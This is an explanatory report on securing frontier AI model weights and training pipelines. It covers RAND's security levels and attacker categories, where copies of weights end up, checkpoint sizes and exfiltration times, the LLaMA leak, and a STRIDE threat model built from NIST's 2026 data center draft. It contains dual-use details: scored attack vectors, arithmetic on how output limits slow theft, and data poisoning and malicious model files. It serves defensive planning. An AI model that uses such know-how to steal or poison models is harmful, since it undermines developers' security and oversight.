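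Mitiga, a security company, argues that CJA will rarely identify a system administrator's computer as critical because the organization could carry on without it, even though an attacker would want the passwords and network maps on it. Mitiga therefore recommends also studying the routes attackers would take to the crown jewels. MITRE's process allows for this, since a threat assessment follows CJA in Fitzpatrick's briefing, but the objection is a good one against organizations that stop after listing their crown jewels.

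Maps also go out of date. Caralli and colleagues describe an OCTAVE Allegro assessment as a snapshot. An organization that repeats it on a fixed schedule can miss important changes in between, while one that waits for a significant change can overlook small changes that add up. Caralli and colleagues suggest that some organizations may need to do both. At an AI company, where a training job may write a new checkpoint every few hours, even a monthly review would miss many changes.

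Heinbockel and colleagues keep their map in a database, so an analyst can look up what the loss of a particular satellite would affect, based on current data. A developer could update such a database automatically from its storage and access records. Those records wouldn't show what is on a whiteboard or in someone's memory, so people would still have to check the physical and human containers.

### Over-classification

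If an organization marks too much information as sensitive, the ratings stop being useful. Goitein lists reviews going back to 1956 that found the US government classifying too much. In one, a 1970 task force thought the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 percent. Some of the secrets were absurd, such as a report on shark attacks that the Navy kept classified until 1958 and a US diplomat's description of a typical wedding in Dagestan, which was marked Confidential.

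Nobody knows how much over-classification there is. A National Security Council official from the Reagan years estimated that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. Secrecy News' *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (2004) reports that when a congressman pressed Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, for a figure, she replied, "How about if I say 50-50?" Both figures are guesses, though by people who knew the system well.

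The Defense Department's inspector general found discrepancies in 70 percent of the documents it reviewed, according to FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*. But these were procedural faults such as incorrect markings, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the documents should have been public.

The last government-wide counts of classification decisions are for 2017. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* gives 58,501 original decisions to classify information and 49 million derivative ones, in which people marked new documents because they contained already classified information. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. An AI developer would see something similar if every summary, chart and email about a secret experiment took on the experiment's rating.

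*Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* puts the government's spending on classification at $16.2 billion in the 2015 fiscal year, though much of that presumably protected real secrets. *Over-classification* (2023) describes complaints from senior Pentagon officials that secrecy has slowed innovation in military space programs and prevented cooperation with allies. Goitein argues that over-classification also makes real secrets less safe, because officials who see trivial information marked as secret lose respect for the rules and cut corners, and because the government has to give more people clearances so that they can do their jobs.

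Goitein blames overclassification on incentives. Officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while none has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. A security team at an AI company could easily behave the same way, since it would be blamed for a leak but not if two groups ran the same experiment because neither could see the other's results. The company has a stronger reason than a government agency to correct this, because it could lose its lead if its research slows.

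One possible remedy is to give every restriction an end date. The US government does this, with mixed results. Its default period is 10 years, but in several years officials chose 25-year periods more often than periods of 10 years or less. Agencies have also ignored the rule that most information becomes public automatically after 25 years. An AI developer could set much shorter periods, because rivals often discover the same techniques. It could also let each restriction lapse unless someone makes a case for renewing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a classification. A company could offer such rewards at little cost.

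## RAND's 2024 report on model weights and where the copies are kept

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US nonprofit research organization RAND, builds its threat model around one asset, the model weights. The report introduced the security levels SL1 to SL5.

*Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on weights partly because of their value. They are the product of the chips, data and research used to train a frontier model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model like GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

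Nevo and colleagues also considered how easy each asset is to protect. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many people at the company need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources that the developer doesn't control. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who use them need only the model's output. Crown Jewels Analysis wouldn't account for this difference because it ranks assets by what would fail without them. It is sensible to start with an asset that is both valuable and possible to protect, but that doesn't prove that weights matter more than the research behind them.

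The report covers only theft, not sabotage, outages or poisoned data. It also excludes models that their developers have published, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each of the report's security levels should stop most attacks from the matching category.

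| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | What the level adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage on servers only, stronger encryption, tracking of copies |
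| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | A few central storage locations, no direct reading of the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, output limits built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

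The report puts crime syndicates and resentful researchers together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. The researcher has far less money than a syndicate but may already have access to the model. As a result, a developer that has reached SL2 can still lose its weights to its own staff.

OC4 and OC5 operations differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A developer therefore has to guess how much a foreign government wants its model, which is harder to find out than what that government can do.

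### How experts scored 38 attacks

RAND's 2024 report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. The company staff knew the systems firsthand, but they also had an interest in requirements their employers could meet.

The authors compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, from the interviews and published literature. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented considered it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. The experts then helped score how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed, from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. This table gives one example from each of the nine categories.

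| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Attacking software that lacks an available update | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking an employee | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Exploiting faulty code in the login system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
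| AI-specific attacks (5) | Reconstructing weights from the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access (7) | Planting a malicious portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising a supplier's service or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

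The scores are for one attempt against an average technology company with only basic security. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't get them. Low scores can still add up to a serious risk over many attempts. If ten amateurs each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a poorly protected copy, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

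The scores are less precise than they look, and a difference of one point probably means little. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they disagreed with. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion. RAND also held workshops where the experts could debate, and threw out claims that known cases disproved. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about hacking than about spies and break-ins. RAND suspects that the scores are, if anything, too low, because states' most advanced attacks rarely become public.

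To turn scores into levels, RAND generally assigned a defense to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. For example, bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, and a program against insider threats first appears at SL3. But RAND adjusted the results with the experts instead of following a formula. A poorly protected copy scores 2 even for amateurs, yet tracking copies is an SL2 measure, so a small developer that stops at SL1 has no defense aimed at this problem.

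The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo and colleagues concluded that reaching SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### What others have built on the scale

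RAND's report presents the levels as a guide to calibration and states that nobody should use them as a standard. Others have since made them a target. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads and which has around 40 members from across the industry. The group aims to give American AI developers the option of SL5 within three years. A draft SL5 standard now exists.

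RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 data centers that only run finished models. They would use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and would need limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. According to the paper, developers could build them today with proven technology, but it recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. If this is right, SL5 is within reach for a narrow use but still far off for training clusters, where researchers change the software every day.

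Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and added a matching scale for algorithmic insights, so a company can now aim for different levels for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research.

### Centralizing the copies

Nevo and colleagues singled out eight urgent measures, most of which a developer could carry out within about a year. One was to move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with access controls. Many other measures depend on this one, since a company can't restrict or log access to a copy it has forgotten. A thief also needs only one copy, so a single neglected storage system can expose the model even if the developer protects all the others well.

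In an appendix, RAND (2024) turns the advice into rules. At SL2, weights may be stored only on servers, not laptops, and employees may not save them as an ordinary file wherever they like. The developer must either block such copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places. Training, research and serving may each have a copy, but researchers can't make another. Anyone who needs a new full copy, such as for a new data center, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. That approval covers a fixed number of copies.

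Researchers still have to work with the model, and SL3 offers three ways to do so without giving them a file they could walk off with:

- They can use functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely on an isolated computer in a room where guards keep storage devices from coming in or going out.

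The limit on output works because weights are so large. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher can take out 1 GB a month. Engineers can compress a model to four bits per weight with decent performance, which would shrink a trillion-parameter model to 500 GB. One researcher would need almost 42 years to smuggle it out. RAND also suggests a maximum of 50 such accounts, but an intruder who controlled all of them could take the whole compressed model in ten months. RAND separately suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights per year, which would be less than 5 GB here. A developer should therefore cap the total as well as each account. Some of the experts thought output limits were extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and too disruptive.

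Centralizing also creates a risk that Nevo and colleagues didn't have to weigh, because they left availability out of the report. If the same administrators run all the central systems, an intruder with their rights can delete every copy at once. The developer would be wise to keep one backup under separate administrators and protect it as strictly as the original.

### Where copies come from

A developer has to find the copies of its model weights before it can centralize them. The table covers a model from training to release. The answers are typical and will vary between companies.

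| Copy | Who can reach it | How long it lasts | How people forget it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | The running program, administrators of the machine | Until the job ends and new data replaces it | Nobody thinks of memory as storage |
| Periodic checkpoints | Training engineers, restart software, storage administrators | Hours for most, years for important ones | The run ends and nobody has the job of deleting them |
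| Backups | Backup software and its administrators | Months or years | Someone deletes the original but not the backup |
| Evaluation copies | Testers and their programs | Weeks or months | The team moves on and leaves the server running |
| Fine-tuned and compressed variants | Research and product teams | As long as the experiment or product | A new name hides which model it came from |
| Researchers' machines | The researcher, IT staff, anyone who steals the machine | Until someone clears the disk | The researcher meant it to be temporary |
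| Cloud partners | The developer's staff, possibly the partner's administrators | The length of the contract, or until the partner wipes the disks | The developer changes data centers and leaves old copies behind |
| Copies for customers or governments | The recipient's staff and contractors | As long as the recipient wants | The developer's inventory covers only its own systems |

The copy of the weights in chip memory is the easiest to overlook. Encryption on disk doesn't protect it, because an ordinary chip has to hold the weights in readable form to calculate with them. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips that became public in January 2024. It let a malicious program on the same machine read data that might include weights from the chip's memory. One remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the rest of the machine while a program uses it.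 Many of the experts considered it the next big step for weight security, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use.

Backups and test systems have exposed data at other technology companies. Attackers obtained Uber's user data from database backups kept in a less secure environment outside the main service. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token granted more permission than its creator intended, so no break-in was needed to reach the data. That much storage could hold 19 copies of the weights of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

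Evaluation copies often lack refusal training, so they need at least as much protection as the released model. Fine-tuned variants (versions trained further for a particular purpose) usually keep most of the original's abilities, so they need similar protection. The exception is when engineers save the extra training as a small add-on, which a thief can't use without the original weights.

Compression makes copies harder to find because it changes the contents of the file. A program that searches for exact duplicates will catch a backup but miss a four-bit version. Searching for large files works better, but engineers often split checkpoints into pieces. If 1,024 chips each save their own part of a 14 TB checkpoint, the pieces are about 14 GB each and could look like ordinary datasets, so the search has to check the total size of each folder. A better solution is to register each variant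 when someone creates it and record which model it came from.

A researcher's copy of the weights is weakly protected and has a good chance of being physically lost or stolen. RAND's closest example is the theft of a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal records on 17.5 million veterans and service members.

Some copies have to leave the company. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI said in October 2023 that it gave the weights of unreleased models only to Microsoft, its technology partner. The exception was narrow, but it meant that any account of where the weights were kept had to include another company's buildings and staff. Serving models to the public adds many more copies in the cloud. At SL3, RAND would require machines that the developer doesn't share with a cloud provider's other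 customers.

### The size of a checkpoint

A full training checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is much larger than the 2 TB of weights in it, because the training program needs more than the weights to continue where it left off. Suppose that it uses Adam, a common training method that keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to decide the next adjustment. The program also keeps a more precise version of each weight, since small adjustments would otherwise disappear in rounding. For each weight, it then saves:

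- 2 bytes for the rounded weight
- 4 bytes for the precise weight
- 4 bytes for each of the two averages

The total is 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB for the whole checkpoint. Other setups have different totals. For example, some programs leave out the rounded weights because they can recreate them.

If the developer keeps 100 checkpoints from a run, they contain 100 sets of weights and take up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 TB). The next table shows how long it would take to copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed.

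| What the thief copies | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at four bits each | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| One full checkpoint | 14 TB | 3 hours |
| 100 full checkpoints | 1.4 PB | 13 days |

The thief would need less than a two-thousandth of the archive. An alarm triggered by copying 10 TB would catch a careless attempt to take a full checkpoint but not the theft of the weights alone. RAND advises developers to assume four-bit weights when they set limits, and then to treat the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, since a thief might make do with part of it.

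To save space, engineers might strip old checkpoints down to the rounded weights. This would shrink the archive from 1.4 PB to 200 TB and save a lot of money, but the archive would still contain 100 sets of weights. Early checkpoints may be of little use to a thief, but the last few could be almost as good as the finished model. For security, the developer should delete late checkpoints it doesn't need and give the rest the same protection as the final version.

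### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. CyberScoop reported that the company approved applicants case by case and gave them the weights. Computing's article *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to March 3, a week after Meta began receiving requests. Someone uploaded the model to the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another without a central server. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page.

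Meta had already sent the files to people outside the company, so leaking them didn't require hacking Meta. The leak most likely came from one of those copies. Meta could check applicants' identities, but it couldn't supervise what happened on their computers. Even if recipients are carefully selected, a leak becomes likely when there are enough of them. If 100 people each had a 1 percent chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent.

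In June 2023, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks and what it had done to prevent abuse. The letter pointed out that Meta, unlike others, had let researchers download the model instead of centralizing access. Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers query the model there. That would have been enough for many tests of the model's behavior, but not for changing the weights or studying them directly. RAND's isolated room would have suited that work better, but offering it to researchers around the world would have been expensive.

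Meta could not get LLaMA back. NTIA's *Public Safety*, an analysis by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that reversing the release of weights isn't feasible. A company can cancel a stolen password in minutes, but it can't revoke a file that runs on other people's machines. Nevo and colleagues write that there had been at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

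### Weights on staff machines in 2025 and 2026

Little public evidence shows how far frontier developers have moved weights off their employees' machines. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that companies had not yet fully implemented their urgent recommendations, including centralization. In May 2025, Thiergart, who was working with the industry on this problem, said that weights were "sometimes" still on researchers' hardware and laptops. Thiergart expected companies to increasingly restrict weights to data centers, but named no companies and gave no numbers.

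Thiergart also estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. Under RAND's rules, a company with weights on laptops hasn't reached SL2. So either the laptops belonged mainly to the companies that were behind, or companies considered themselves nearly at SL2 while still missing one of its basic requirements. Thiergart stressed that none of these estimates came from public statements.

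There seems to be no comparable account from 2026. Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining, partly to improve the security of its weights, suggests that at least one leading developer still thought its security needed work, but it doesn't show where the weaknesses were. Developers could let an outside auditor search employees' machines for weights and publish the result. This would settle the narrower question of whether copies are kept there, without giving attackers much help.

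## NIST's 2026 data center draft and a data-flow diagram of model training

An inventory of a model's copies shows only where the weights are. To see how data becomes weights and who could interfere along the way, an analyst also needs a map of the data center and of the data moving through it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) provides a general map of the data center. It is the initial public draft of NIST Special Publication 800-239, which NIST released on July 27, 2026, after the White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling and staff to a related project.

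### Four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones. The last column of the table adds examples of what each zone would hold at a frontier developer.

| Zone | What it contains | Assets in it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Servers with AI chips, the networks that connect them, training and serving software | Weights in chip memory |
| Data storage | Object stores, file systems, databases | Raw data, checkpoints |
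| Access | Login services, data transfer nodes, the gateway for customers' requests | Customers' prompts |
| Management | Job scheduler, identity system, monitoring tools | Administrators' credentials |

The zones come from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers. An AI data center has the same zones but is more exposed, because it may answer requests from the public and takes in outside data more often. Several customers may also share its chips, and one could break out of a virtual machine and reach another's data.

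The largest AI data centers have so many chips that hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. Engineers therefore save checkpoints often, which leaves more copies of the weights to protect. AI chips also calculate with shorter numbers than scientific computers do, often 8 or 16 bits instead of 32 or 64. This saves memory and power but makes the weights smaller and therefore quicker to steal.

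*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of widely used security standards, notes that traditional defenses concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center, whereas in a training cluster enormous amounts of data move between the chips. Inspecting that data at the speed it moves may be infeasible.

### Categories that NIST has yet to define

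Guo and Tomlinson consider it very important to categorize the security requirements of raw data, intermediate data and models. The draft doesn't do this, so each developer has to work out its own categories. FIPS 199 provides only a format for the ratings.

Intermediate data is probably the hardest to rate. If a developer filters a billion public web pages and tokenizes them, the tokens contain much of the same text but also reveal the data mixture, so they should get a higher confidentiality rating than the pages.

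It is also unclear whether a mid-training checkpoint counts as intermediate data or as a model. Rating it as a model is safer because it contains a full set of weights.

### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A map of zones doesn't show which program sends what to where, so the analyst draws a data-flow diagram. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a Microsoft article that Shostack co-wrote, use five symbols:

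- A circle is a process, meaning a running program.
- Two parallel lines are a data store, such as a file or a database.
- A one-way arrow is a data flow.
- A rectangle is an outside party, which can be a person or another system.
- A dotted line is a trust boundary.

Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* gives examples of trust boundaries, such as the line between the public internet and a private network. A program may have to treat data that crosses a trust boundary as untrusted until it has checked it.

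Hernan and colleagues also give rules for spotting a bad diagram. Data can't appear from nowhere, go into a store that nobody reads, or move without a program to move it. If a diagram shows a checkpoint going straight from one store to another, the analyst has left out the program that copies it and that program's credentials.

The analyst then checks each element for the six kinds of threat in STRIDE. The table gives each threat's definition, from Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, and the places where Hernan and colleagues look for it.

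| Threat | Meaning | Property at risk | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication | Processes, outside parties |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorization | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | Processes, outside parties |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows |
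| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | Authorization | Processes |

Hernan and colleagues warn that checking every element can't prove a system is secure, because threats often appear only when people combine systems. A training pipeline is exposed to this problem because different teams usually build its parts.

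### A diagram of the training pipeline

In a simplified training pipeline for a language model, a transfer node (a server that moves large files in and out of the data center) collects data from outside suppliers and puts it in the raw store. A preprocessing program filters the data, turns it into tokens and saves them in the token store. The training cluster reads the tokens and writes checkpoints to the checkpoint store, which it reads from to restart after a failure.

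A post-training program loads the final checkpoint, trains it further and saves the result in the same store. An evaluation program tests this candidate model. If the approvers are satisfied, a promotion program copies the model to the release registry, and the serving systems load it from there.

| From | To | Trust boundary between | Asset that crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers | Transfer node | Outside world and access zone | Raw data |
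| Transfer node | Raw store | Access and storage zones | Raw data |
| Raw store | Preprocessing | Storage and computing zones | Raw data |
| Preprocessing | Token store | Computing and storage zones | Tokens, data mixture |
| Token store | Training cluster | Storage and computing zones | Tokens, data mixture |
| Training cluster | Checkpoint store, and back after a failure | Computing and storage zones | Weights, training state |
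| Checkpoint store | Post-training, and back | Storage and computing zones | Pretrained weights, then post-trained weights |
| Checkpoint store | Evaluation | Storage zone and the testers' machines | Candidate weights |
| Evaluation | Promotion program | Testers' machines and management zone | Test results |
| Approvers | Promotion program | Staff computers and management zone | Approval |
| Checkpoint store | Promotion program | Storage and management zones | Approved weights |
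| Promotion program | Release registry | Management and storage zones | Approved weights, signature |
| Release registry | Serving systems | Storage zone and serving machines | Released weights |

The diagram leaves out the code repository and the preference data that enters during post-training. Even without them, its six processes, four stores, 15 flows and three outside parties (suppliers, approvers and serving systems) produce 99 STRIDE questions. An analyst who starts from assets can pick out the crossings that matter most. Data ingest is the most exposed to outsiders, writing a checkpoint moves a full set of weights into storage, and a mistake in promoting a model can reach every customer.

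### Taking in outside data

Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get text into the raw store. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that control over one component usually gives an attacker a weaker kind of control over the whole. A website's owner can write anything on its pages, but can only add to the dataset, not read or replace the rest of it. Adding text may still do damage, because a small number of poisoned examples can change a model's output.

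Tampering on the way to the data center is easier to stop. The supplier can compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and send the hashes through a separate channel. The transfer node can then recompute them on arrival and check that they match. Matching hashes don't prove that the supplier's original was clean, so the developer also has to screen the contents. Each supplier should have its own account to prevent spoofing, and each account needs a storage quota so that a flood of files can't fill the raw store and block other deliveries.

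A developer who discovers a poisoned file months after it arrived needs to know who delivered it and which models trained on it. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. Operators can record which training run used a file with ordinary bookkeeping, but measuring how much that file changed the weights is far harder.

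A malformed PDF or video could exploit a flaw in the program that opens it and let an attacker run code inside the data center. The developer can open new files on an isolated machine that has no credentials for other systems. Other suppliers deliver checkpoints and software libraries, and *From Models to Services* (2026), an analysis of models that companies offer as a service, puts them behind the same trust boundary as suppliers of text. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, through a malicious package called torchtriton.

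Data can also leave the data center through the transfer node. The account that writes raw data should have no permission to read checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson also mention limits on transfer speeds for some high-security sites. The limit on outgoing traffic can't be zero, because downloading a file requires sending requests. But a limit of 10 megabits per second would increase the time needed to steal a 500 GB compressed model from seven minutes, on the fast connection in the earlier example, to more than four and a half days.

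### Writing a checkpoint

When the training program saves a checkpoint, each group of chips writes its own part, and one program writes an index of all the parts. After a failure, the cluster loads the newest checkpoint with a complete index.

| STRIDE threat | What could happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another job poses as the training run and saves its own checkpoint | A separate identity for each run |
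| Tampering | Someone alters a part, and training continues from it | A hash of each part, a signed index, storage that blocks overwriting |
| Repudiation | An engineer replaces a checkpoint from a shared account and denies it | Personal accounts, logs that training staff can't edit |
| Information disclosure | Someone copies the weights | Encryption, access to one run's folder only |
| Denial of service | Someone deletes the checkpoints, or the store fills up | Two-party authorization for deletion, reserved space, separately managed backups |
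| Elevation of privilege | A checkpoint with hidden code runs it when the cluster restarts | A format that holds only numbers, a signature check before loading |

Hashing takes little time. If 1,024 machines each hash their own 14 GB part of a 14 TB checkpoint at 1 GB per second, they finish in 14 seconds.

A correct hash shows that nobody changed the file after the training program saved it, but the weights may have been wrong when they were saved. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns an incorrect result without reporting an error. The training program would then save and sign the wrong numbers. An intruder who controlled the program could also make it save and sign wrong numbers on purpose. To catch either problem, the developer can repeat a sample of training steps on other machines and compare the results, allowing for small differences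 in rounding.

A restricted file format may not stop every attack on the cluster. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) considers malicious model files from outside sources, which can attack a computer when it loads, runs or trains the model. The paper assumes the attacker can hide code in the file and also abuse the framework's legitimate functions. An intruder who altered an internal checkpoint could presumably do the same, so the cluster should verify the file's signature before opening it.

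Two-party authorization makes sense for deleting checkpoints but not for loading them after a failure, because that may happen several times a day. Engineers can reduce the number of loads with a technique described by Guo and Tomlinson, in which the surviving machines recompute only the lost part of a training step, so the cluster doesn't have to go back to a checkpoint.

An analyst might draw the cluster and the checkpoint store inside one trust boundary because the same company runs both. Hernan and colleagues would still examine a flow inside a boundary, but with less effort than one that crosses the internet. That default is sensible for most software, but in model training it would give raw web pages more scrutiny than the weights, so the analyst should consider the asset's value as well as the flow's exposure.

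### Promoting a model to release

Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into production, partly so that staff don't deploy the wrong one by accident. This does little good unless the approval applies to an exact file. Suppose testers approve a model called "candidate 7" on Monday, and an engineer saves a new version under the same name on Tuesday. The promotion program would release a model that nobody had tested. A safer procedure has four steps:

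1. The evaluation program hashes the candidate, tests it and records the results with the hash.
2. Two approvers review the results and sign an approval for that hash.
3. The promotion program hashes the file again, checks both approvals and copies the file to the registry.
4. The promotion program signs the hash together with the model's name and version, and the serving systems reject anything else.

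The signature has to cover the name and version because an attacker could otherwise substitute a different model that also has a genuine signature. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking the history of models and data, describes a similar threat, in which a malicious hub supplies a model with another model's signature. *Atlas* assumes that whoever verifies the signatures is trustworthy. A developer can't rely on that assumption if the administrators who could swap a checkpoint also run the promotion program.

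Engineers should compress the model before the final tests, because compressing it afterward would change its hash and perhaps its behavior. The procedure should also reject versions without refusal training, which could otherwise reach customers by mistake.

The test results need protection too. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that someone who manipulates them can influence the training settings a developer chooses, so a false result could affect later models as well as the release. The evaluation program should be able to add results but not edit old ones or write to the registry. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for securing machine-learning pipelines, recommends registries that keep earlier versions. If an intruder corrupts the newest release, the developer can return to the previous one.

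### What the diagram leaves out

Servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a small computer that works independently of the server's operating system and lets administrators restart the machine and install firmware remotely. Training data doesn't pass through the controller, so it is easy to leave off a data-flow diagram, even though an attacker who controls it may be able to take over the server. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive systems in the data center, because a break-in there could spread across the cluster.

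Permissions are just as easy to miss. An arrow from the raw store to the preprocessing program shows what the program reads, but the program's account may have permission to read much more. If that account can also open the checkpoint store, there is a route to the weights that the diagram doesn't show.

People also create routes. An engineer who opens a command line on a training machine to investigate a stalled run may be able to read the weights from memory. Hernan and colleagues likewise note that an attacker who can read a program's memory might not need to break into the database. The diagram also omits copies that people make by hand, such as the forgotten checkpoint in the earlier storage-bucket example. Guo and Tomlinson discuss management controllers in some detail but give no rules for debugging access or permissions on shared storage.

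Diagrams also go out of date whenever someone adds a program. *SecMLOps* recommends managing infrastructure with tools such as Terraform, which let engineers describe servers and settings in code. A developer that does this can generate much of the diagram from the code and compare it with the actual permissions and access logs. If the logs show a plotting tool reading checkpoints and the diagram doesn't, either the diagram is wrong or someone has opened a route that the developer should close. The developer can also block any code change that gives a program access to the checkpoint store until the author of the change has updated the threat model. Neither measure will find copies on machines that the developer doesn't manage.

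### Comments on the draft and NIST's control overlays

NIST took comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until September 25, 2026, but doesn't appear to have published the comments or a revised version. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft is voluntary for private companies but could be incorporated into federal contracts, as other NIST publications have been. It adds that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility of data center operators, their customers and model owners, but emphasizes the operators more. A developer that rents its data center will therefore have to specify each party's security duties in its contract.

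Work on the missing parts has started. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced a workshop for the week before the draft came out, on topics including buildings, power and personnel.

NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI systems. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project will cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name in October 2026 because of an executive order on the terms federal agencies use.

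The overlay for developers would be the most useful for a training pipeline. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as mapping SP 800-53 controls to the model artifacts that an earlier NIST publication identified as critical for security. In an outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) planned to issue a draft of the first overlay, on predictive AI, by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On October 20, the project page still listed only the outline and a 2025 concept paper.

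One sample control in the outline would have organizations consider giving each training pipeline its own identity and limiting it to specific datasets, model files and computers. Another calls for vulnerability scans after significant changes to a model or pipeline.

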